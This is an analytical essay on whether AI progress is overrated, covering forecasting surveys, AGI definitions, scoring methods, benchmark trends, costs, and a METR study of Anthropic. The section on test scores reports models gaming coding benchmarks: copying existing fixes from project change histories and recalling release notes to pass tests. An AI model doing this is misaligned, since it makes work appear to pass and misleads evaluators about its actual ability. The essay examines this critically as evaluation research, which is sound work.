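# Is progress in machine learning overrated? How breakthroughs shape forecasts of AI capability

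## What is claimed when AI progress is called overrated

Nearly all the AI systems now in the news come from machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. People disagree about how impressive these systems are. In October, Todd (2026) argued in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that for 18 months nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In November, Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the best-known charts of AI progress badly overstate what AI can do in real work.

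Todd's and Naam's verdicts are compatible because the two made different comparisons. Todd compared people's forecasts with what happened, mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. Naam compared benchmark results, and the forecasts people build on them, with records of the work AI does inside OpenAI and Google. Forecasters could easily have underestimated benchmark scores even if those scores overstate what AI does at work.

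To check the claim that AI progress is overrated, one has to know who rated it and what they were rating. By Todd's count, superforecasters (people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments, not necessarily AI experts) and the general public most underestimated progress over a recent 18-month period. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The claim that almost everyone underestimated progress also needs some care. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the best 2025 score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard maths problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%.

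### Four things that people rate

Someone who calls AI progress overrated may mean only that a single result is overrated. METR, a research group in Berkeley, keeps a running record of AI systems' time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In February 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, double the estimate for the previous leader, which had come out two months before. But METR's confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, as Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks left that could show its limit, and Lee concluded that nobody could tell a real speed-up from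 a statistical artefact. Anyone who quoted 12 hours as a firm number overrated the measurement, but they did not necessarily overrate the model, because the interval extends much further above 12 hours than below it.

A judgement about the general rate of progress rests on many results over months or years, so one shaky measurement matters much less to it. The usual mistake in such judgements is to pick the wrong trend. Todd traces many of his errors to early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last or fall back to the older pace. He put his forecasts about halfway between the two, and the faster pace held. A forecaster can be confident about the rate while being unsure of the individual figures. In November, METR staff Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities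 that bear on AI research were improving fast and also getting harder to measure.

Turning a rate of progress into a date for human-level AI (a system that matches people at nearly all mental work) also requires an assumption about how much progress is still needed. Two people can agree on every benchmark trend and still give dates decades apart, because one thinks the benchmarks cover most of what is needed and the other thinks they cover a small part. Dates are also hard to check. A forecast of human-level AI by 2020 has already failed, but a forecast of 2060 cannot be shown to be too late until a system arrives that people accept as human-level. The record so far can therefore reveal only the dates that were too early, so it does not show that forecasters always err in that direction.

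The claim can also be about practical effects, such as jobs, economic growth and company revenue. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three stages in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and RAND staff checked. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then reaches widely used products, and later measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, the usual name for human-level AI) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first took up electricity. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI must take as long, since companies can distribute software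 almost instantly, and they note that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. This is good evidence that adoption can be fast, but weaker evidence that productivity gains, which were what lagged with electricity, will be fast too.

Everyday complaints about AI hype run these together. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype*, a guide for policymakers, goes through six common doubts:

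- whether AI investment is a bubble;
- whether AI is only getting better at taking tests;
- whether basic mistakes will hold it back;
- whether it will go the way of the metaverse and other crazes;
- whether current methods are hitting their limits;
- whether large effects are decades away.

The doubt about tests concerns what a single result means, while the doubt about limits concerns how fast AI will improve in future. Basic mistakes matter mainly for AI's practical effects. The comparison with the metaverse is based on how often this kind of excitement has ended badly, not on AI's abilities. There can be a bubble in AI shares even if the technology does everything its makers promised.

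The same person can forecast one of these matters well and another badly. Todd underrated AI's progress in maths. He forecast a top FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but by September the score was 94%. He was about right on the wider economy, where he expected little visible effect on GDP and employment by now. He may have overrated revenue. His median forecast for the leading AI companies was $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, which he suspects was too high, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July.

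### Dates, medians and scores

A careful forecaster spreads her probability over many years instead of naming one, which gives a probability distribution over dates. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, displays such distributions in a compact form. In August 2025, the display for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) read 19 April 2027, with 9 January 2026 and 5 June 2030 in brackets. The users put a quarter of their probability before the January date, half before the April date and three quarters before the June date. The April date is the median forecast, which a forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late. A quarter of the probability lay after June 2030, so an arrival in 2032 would be consistent with this forecast.

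The distribution is also lopsided. The first of those dates is only 15 months before the median, while the last is more than three years after it. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates like this, the most likely date (the mode) tends to fall before the median. This affects how people judge *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of a very fast AI takeoff. Todd notes that it represented a modal forecast, which was earlier than a median one. A scenario set at the mode of such a distribution will turn out too early more often than not, even if the distribution is sound.

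Probabilities need scoring in a different way from dates, because a forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong on its own. One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% come true. Another is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose that a forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens, 60% to one that does not, and 20% to another that does not:

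((0.9 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² + (0.2 − 0)²) / 3 = (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 3 ≈ 0.14

Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Someone who gave each of these three events a one-third chance would be perfectly calibrated, since one in three did happen. They would still score 0.22, only slightly better, because their forecasts don't distinguish the likely event from the unlikely ones. Squaring the errors penalizes confident misses heavily. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by December 2027. OpenAI claimed such a solution in September 2026, and if mathematicians confirm it, the penalty for that forecast is 0.86.

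A Brier score means little by itself, because it depends on how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow, which is no achievement. The score is useful mainly for comparing forecasters on the same questions. Forecasters who score well on short-term questions may not do as well on long-term ones. Sarma and colleagues observe that Metaculus's pooled forecasts have been well calibrated on questions with known answers, but nobody has a track record on the arrival of AGI, because it would be the first event of its kind.

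### Why the definition changes the date

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* surveyed a standing panel in April and May 2026, using a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

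The 2050 forecast assumes that AGI comes at all, a condition that is easy to drop when repeating the number. The answers give an 80% chance that AGI comes this century and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all. Multiplying them gives a 40% chance by 2050, and on these answers the chance reaches 50% sometime in the late 2050s. This arithmetic is rough because it multiplies the middle answers to two separate questions, but it is less rough than the summary "experts expect AGI in 2050."

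Metaculus's "weakly general AI" is a much lower bar. In an early wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation;
- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
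- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

A typical college graduate could do all of this, and none of it tests performance in an occupation. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) already described it as easier than full human-level intelligence, when the median forecast was 2036. In late October 2026, the median on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 and the lower quartile was 23 September 2026, which had already passed. A forecast can reasonably include past dates because the question counts from the day a qualifying system becomes public, even if the judges recognise it only later, but forecasts that users never updated could produce the same effect.

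The two medians are about 23 years apart. Some of the gap may come from who answered, since 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* warns that Metaculus users seem unusually keen on AI. But different definitions can produce gaps this large within a single survey. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although most readers would treat the two descriptions as the same.

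A harder definition also doesn't always match the work that people care about. Metaculus's second question, on "general AI", includes robotics. 80,000 Hours objects that this makes the definition too strict, because a system could do remote office jobs or help with science long before it could handle physical objects. It also considers the definition too loose, because it omits long projects and new scientific insights.

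The definition even affects how much a year of news seems to matter. On the "weakly general" question, which Anthony (2020) wrote, the median in late October 2025 was 17 October 2027, and it moved only six weeks earlier over the next year. Over the same year, the median for "general AI" moved from June 2033 to November 2030. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a 2026 chart of how individuals revised their forecasts, comes with the caveat that the same person often means different things by AGI at different times, so some apparent revisions may reflect a new definition.

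In 2026 the argument has three main camps. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus represents those who think progress is overrated. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that a system that succeeds half the time on software tasks has not shown general intelligence. Todd represents those who think most people, including experts, have underrated progress. Naam accepts that AI's capabilities are impressive but holds that test results, and the forecasts people extrapolate from them, far exceed what AI achieves in real work.

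## The case that progress is overrated

Most people who think AI progress is overrated agree that AI systems have become useful, but doubt that their impressive results put them close to general intelligence. Marcus (2026) even expects machines to surpass people one day, writing in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that superintelligence is "not true yet, though presumably true eventually". He disputes that language models, the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are most of the way there.

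### Who holds this view, and who has moved

Marcus has argued for over twenty years that neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting huge numbers of internal values, are not enough by themselves. He now says that AI companies privately agree. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) describes a November 2026 interview in which he said that since late 2023 these companies have surrounded their models with conventional, rule-following software while telling the public that bigger models explain the progress. Programmers call this software a harness, and Marcus calls the combination neurosymbolic AI. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was hitting a wall and needed to be combined with rules. If companies have since combined them, he may have been right about the method, but his old argument no longer gives a reason to expect the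 combined systems to stall.

One piece of evidence for him is the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which the company accidentally published in March 2026. University researchers estimated that 98.4% of the code is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model specifies an action and the program carries it out. But the share of code is weak evidence of where the ability comes from, because a model's skill lies in its learned values, which are not lines of code.

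Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, has not changed his mind. In July 2026 he said that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He often compares a model with a four-year-old, and Kiến Thức's *"Bố già AI" bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* gives his figures. A typical model is trained on about 60 terabytes of text. The child has been awake for 16,000 hours and, at 2 megabytes a second, has taken in roughly 100 terabytes through the eyes. LeCun concludes that AI must learn how the physical world works, not only how people write about it. The comparison counts raw data, though, and most of what the eyes take in repeats from one second to the next. LeCun also has a stake in the answer, since his new company, AMI, has raised a reported $1 billion to build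 AI of this kind, known as "world models".

François Chollet created ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that test how well a system handles something new. In 2024 he called language models a dead end for AGI and said that OpenAI had set the field back five to ten years by drawing money away from other ideas, a remark that Afifi-Sabet revisits in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. ARC Prize has since become more positive. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its staff describe the model, released in September 2026, as a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", though not AGI. Chollet reviewed the post before publication, but it contains no retraction of his claim that language models are a dead end.

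Andrej Karpathy, another prominent AI researcher, has changed his view the most. In October 2025 he thought AGI was a decade away. By December he had tried new coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step programming work on their own. Twyman's *Daily AI Report from D.C.* recounts that he compared their effect on his profession to a magnitude 9 earthquake. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports that he went further in October 2026, saying that advanced AI could finish in weeks what had taken experienced professionals years. He added that most professionals still see only a modest benefit. He gave no new date for AGI in either remark, so the clear change is in his view of what AI can do now.

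These doubts were common among researchers in early 2025. That March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked 475 AI researchers whether scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI. As Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

The question behind the 76% figure asked about one route to AGI, not when AGI would arrive, though people often cite the figure as a forecast that AGI is far off. A researcher who expects a new method next year would give the same answer as one who expects AGI in 2100. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in April 2026 that continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning were all unsolved. He still expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.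 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, comes closer to the position that the respondents rejected. In February 2026 he restated his old hypothesis that new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and length of training. But if Marcus is right that companies stopped relying on size alone in 2023, the 76% were judging a strategy that nobody still followed in its pure form.

### Failures on unfamiliar problems

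Marcus's central argument starts from how neural networks learn. He told Leah Hoffmann in an interview for the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* that neural networks, as people usually use them, are function approximators. Training adjusts the network until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The outputs are then usually sensible for new cases that resemble the examples, but training doesn't ensure that they are right for cases unlike any of them. Similarly, many different curves can pass through the same ten points and then lie far apart beyond the last one. Marcus first made this criticism in 1998, about much smaller networks.

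Users cannot easily tell when a problem is unfamiliar to the model. Marcus noted in a list drafted in summer 2025 and published in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that language models misread clocks, miscounted letters, made illegal chess moves, and had no serious ability to judge how likely their own beliefs were to be true. Users therefore have to check all of a model's work, including the parts it does well. Marcus compares this with self-driving cars, which could get around Menlo Park a decade earlier but had still not faced a winter in Buffalo.

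He concludes from this that high scores on familiar kinds of problems cannot establish general intelligence, which requires reliable performance on unfamiliar ones. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* presents this as what the field believed for many years.

An obvious objection is that people fail in the same ways. When researchers at Apple found that models broke down on harder versions of logic puzzles, critics pointed out that many people also fail the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Marcus accepted the point in Communications of the ACM's *A knockout blow for LLMs* but replied that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. That is a reasonable standard, but it is stricter than matching people, so anyone who adopts it should expect AGI to arrive later.

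The more damaging reply is that AI overcame several of the obstacles on such lists soon after someone named them. In summer 2025 Marcus saw no evidence that AI could outcompete scientists and technologists except in menial work, such as autocomplete for code. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that by autumn 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote over 80% of the code its engineers merged, and OpenAI was claiming a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. These are the companies' own claims, and the share of code Claude wrote doesn't measure its share of the thinking behind that code, but both claims describe work beyond autocomplete.

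Marcus also listed the lack of a stable model of the world, and ARC-AGI-3 bears directly on that. Its simple turn-based games come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% under the same conditions. ARC Prize's staff watched Astra work out each game's mechanics and write them down as compact logical rules. They had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people to master a new game, but under more favourable conditions, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

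This record should make anyone wary of predicting that a particular task will stay out of reach, but it counts less against Marcus's general argument. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, as ARC Prize itself stresses, and success in one unfamiliar setting doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour in another.

### Answers that a computer can check

Another argument is that the gains are real but narrow. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This works best when marking is fast, cheap and accurate. A program can run a piece of code or check a number against the right answer within seconds, but nothing can mark a new cancer treatment that quickly. If most of the gains come from this kind of training, a forecaster cannot assume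 that the trend in maths and coding will extend to the rest of human work.

The best evidence is in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fitted curves to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of them: METR's time horizons, an index of maths benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The faster pace appeared with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch warns that all three measures focus heavily on programming and maths, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

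The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up even though it is also a programming test with automatic scoring, so it supports the argument less well than it seems to. It gives the model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies have not focused their training on such conditions. If so, the gains depend on what companies choose to train for, and easy checking is only one reason for that choice. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch could have missed a change.

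Epoch's four measures include very little hard-to-check work, so none of this shows that progress on such work is slow. The checkable area has also grown quickly. Three years before its Navier–Stokes claim, OpenAI was describing its models as good at grade-school maths. And programming is an unusually important narrow skill, because AI systems are software. The Korea Times article counters that a lack of ideas rarely holds a project back, and points out that the scientists' laboratory at Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, while 80% went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium. But the bomb needed the scientists as well as the plants, as Robert Oppenheimer told Congress, so their small share of the cost doesn't mean they were unimportant.

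### The cost of the best results

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different doubt in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* in December 2025. METR's headline time horizons show the best a model can do regardless of expense. Ord calculates what that performance costs per hour of human work replaced, dividing the cost of an AI attempt at a task on the edge of the model's ability by the time a skilled person would need. If horizons and costs both triple every year, this hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, the hourly cost rises, and the longest tasks AI can do become steadily less worth giving to it.

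Ord read the costs off a METR chart. Each model has a point where its hourly cost is lowest, beyond which extra spending buys less and less. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at that point and $13 near its limit. OpenAI's o3 rose from $40 to $350, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. At o3's limit, a task that takes a person an hour and a half cost $525 to attempt. Since o3 failed half of such tasks, each success cost about $1,050, compared with $180 for the engineer.

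Ord calls this moderate evidence. His chart covered few models, and METR's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that may have been several times too high. He also compared costs with time horizons rather than release dates, so his data suggest that models with longer horizons cost more per hour, but do not directly show costs rising over time.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord looked only at models that led the field when they came out. Epoch agrees that hard tasks are expensive when AI first manages them, but estimates that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability then falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. One OpenAI model produced 43 million tokens (fragments of words) to score about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark in April 2025, and another needed 5 million that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so Epoch estimates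 that the price of that score fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

Both analyses can be right, and together they imply a delay between AI first performing a task and matching the human price. If AI starts at ten times the human price and its cost falls five- to tenfold a year, it matches the human price after 12 to 17 months. If it starts at a hundred times the human price, it takes 24 to 34 months. So even if starting prices rise exponentially, as Ord fears, the delay grows only linearly. The weakest part of this estimate is Epoch's rate, which was measured on benchmarks, where small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well. Epoch also acknowledges that the fall may slow.

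### How a test score can overstate ability

Even in programming, where AI has improved so much, a score can overstate a model's ability. The model may have seen the answers during training or may look them up during the test, the tests may accept incomplete work, or the harness may do part of the task.

SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of coding ability, has 500 problems from real open-source projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the unfixed code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned. One set looked for a function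 called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. These faults hide some of a model's ability because they reject correct solutions.

OpenAI also found contamination, which has the opposite effect. It used one model to test what three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce about the problems, and all three gave details of some of the original fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave exact line numbers. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled the software's release notes, which described a setting that the tests required but the problem description left out.

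OpenAI had good reason to stop reporting the score. The faulty problems made up about 16% of the benchmark. If models could pass them only by remembering the answers, the highest possible score without memorization was about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Further gains could easily have come from memory. OpenAI did not estimate how many points memory had already added, so the audit shows that the score had become a poor guide to programming ability but does not show that the models couldn't program.

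OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Engineers judged 34.1% to be broken, and an AI-assisted review flagged 27.4%. In 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little, which lets incomplete fixes pass. Roughly another 25% had faults that tend to make good solutions fail, which hides ability. An independent audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable as written. If a quarter of the tasks really were unsolvable, no model could honestly have scored above 75%. The best score was 80.3%, so either some of those tasks were solvable or models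 passed them with help they should not have had.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' own change histories, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, relays a more detailed study by Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor blocked access to the histories and restricted the internet, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The 14-point drop is large, but the model had looked up answers to about 55% of all tasks, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks unaided.

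The harness mattered even more on ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize tested Astra in two ways and published both results on the same day. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran each version at several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

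| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

Astra did better at its lowest setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it, and for less money. The comparison that spread after the launch set Astra's 99.9%, which came from the adapter, against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and The Next Web had itself printed the two figures side by side without saying so. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt on Astra beating the human baseline for moves on 96% of levels, but the quotation does not mention that this result also came from the adapter.

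The 99.9% still reflects Astra's own ability, though, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games. It only keeps Astra from losing its reasoning between moves, a problem human players don't have, so the Standard score may understate how well Astra learns. The Standard scores are the fair way to compare models, and their rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, clearly labeled.

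## The case that progress is underrated

People who think AI progress is underrated argue that the ability behind test scores has grown at a fairly even pace. In their view, the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 looks sudden mainly because it comes from a single test. Anyone who projected the underlying growth forward would have expected leaps like this one, without knowing which test would show the next.

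### Even growth and sudden scores

Individual benchmarks don't last long enough to show an even pace of progress. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models master a new benchmark soon after it appears, researchers replace it with a harder one, and nobody can compare the scores on the two. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on dozens of academic subjects. The leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on it since 2024, so the differences between them may be random noise. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test from early 2025, the top score rose from an initial 13.4% to 44.7% in about a year.

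The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this with a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI spells out the formula for a maths index of the same kind:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A computer then searches for the values that best fit all the recorded results. An easy old benchmark and a hard new one end up on the same scale because some models were tested on both or other benchmarks link them. The ECI applies this idea to scores on whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but only differences between scores are meaningful, so this doesn't mean GPT-5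 is 15% more capable.

The formula also shows how steady growth in ability can produce sudden jumps in a benchmark score. Suppose that ability rises by 15 points a year, and that every 5 points add one unit of log-odds on some benchmark. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the score, and adding one unit changes the score less near 0% or 100% than near 50%. A score that starts at 5% will be 18% after six months, 50% after a year, 82% after 18 months and 95% after two years. It rises by 13 percentage points in the first six months, 32 in each of the next two six-month periods and 13 in the last. Someone who watched only this benchmark would see slow progress, a breakthrough and then a slowdown, even though ability grew at the same rate throughout.

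ARC Prize's two most recent puzzle benchmarks followed a similar course. When it released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, the best reasoning models had single-digit scores. These are some of the later results that ARC Prize verified, with the Standard harness figure for Astra:

| Benchmark | Date | Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | August 2025 | GPT-5 | 9.9% | −2.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45.1% | −0.2 |
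| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (updated) | 84.6% | 1.7 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

Measured in log-odds, progress on ARC-AGI-3 was steady at about one unit a month, though in percentage points it seems to have sped up sharply, with a gain of 30 points in the four months to July and 33 in the next six weeks. ARC-AGI-2 also shows a nearly constant pace, of 0.6 to 0.7 log-odds units a month. The late-summer surge on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore not have been a change of pace. This is rough evidence, since there are only two intervals for each benchmark, and log-odds fit ARC-AGI-3 loosely because its score also depends on how many moves the model needs. The pace itself was still remarkable, since ARC-AGI-2 went from nearly unsolved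 to mostly solved in 11 months and ARC-AGI-3 did so in less than six.

The ECI covers a longer period and has one clear break. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The faster pace has roughly held. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

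So the trend can change too, and a forecaster in early 2024 who expected the slower pace to continue would have been badly wrong. It is also unclear whether the pace is constant or still rising. In Epoch AI's test of different curves, separate straight lines for reasoning models and for other models predicted best, but several curves that keep getting steeper also did well.

A steady trend in the index is little help in predicting which practical abilities will come next. Second Thoughts notes that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

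### Three claims that progress had stalled

If scores move in jumps, people who judge by the latest release will often think progress has stopped. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* on 10 March 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The essay was a very poor guide to the year that followed. But Marcus was right about one of his main complaints, that deep learning is too unreliable for uses where mistakes can do serious harm. Both systems stated falsehoods confidently, and newer models sometimes still do.

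The reports of November 2024 had better evidence. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and Bloomberg reported similar problems at Google and Anthropic. The reports were accurate about those models. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and stopped offering it to developers within five months. Yet in July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Those were reasoning models, whose gains did not come mainly from size. OpenAI had been selling a preview of the first reasoning model, o1, for two months when the reports appeared.

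GPT-5 came out in August 2025 to widespread disappointment. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* whether AI would get much better than this. ECI scores partly support them. In December 2024, o1 had about 142 points, so at 15 points a year the best model in August should have had about 152. GPT-5 had 150, which put it about seven weeks behind. But in the next six months, METR's estimate of the longest time horizon rose from about three and a half hours to about 12. The rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores shown in the table, from 9.9% to 84.6%, also happened in those six months.

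The sceptics had noticed real weaknesses in a model or method, but they wrongly concluded that AI as a whole would slow down. Companies either had another method already, as in 2024, or soon improved the one they had. Three failed claims of a stall are a small sample, and people are more likely to remember the claims that failed spectacularly. A future claim could be right, but a disappointing release is weak evidence for one, because some models will fall below the trend line even when progress is steady.

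### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence that the pace has changed again comes from inside one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, describes an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff saw scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, and records of how employees used AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, and the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people.

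METR concluded that in October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and which a program or another model can mark. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The comparison period begins in March 2024, just before the earlier speed-up in the ECI, so METR has not simply found that speed-up again.

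The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts for chance but not for METR's choices about which models to include and how to fit the lines. Bot Mutiny reports that reasonable alternatives gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Some speed-up therefore seems likely, but its size is less certain than it appears from the narrower interval.

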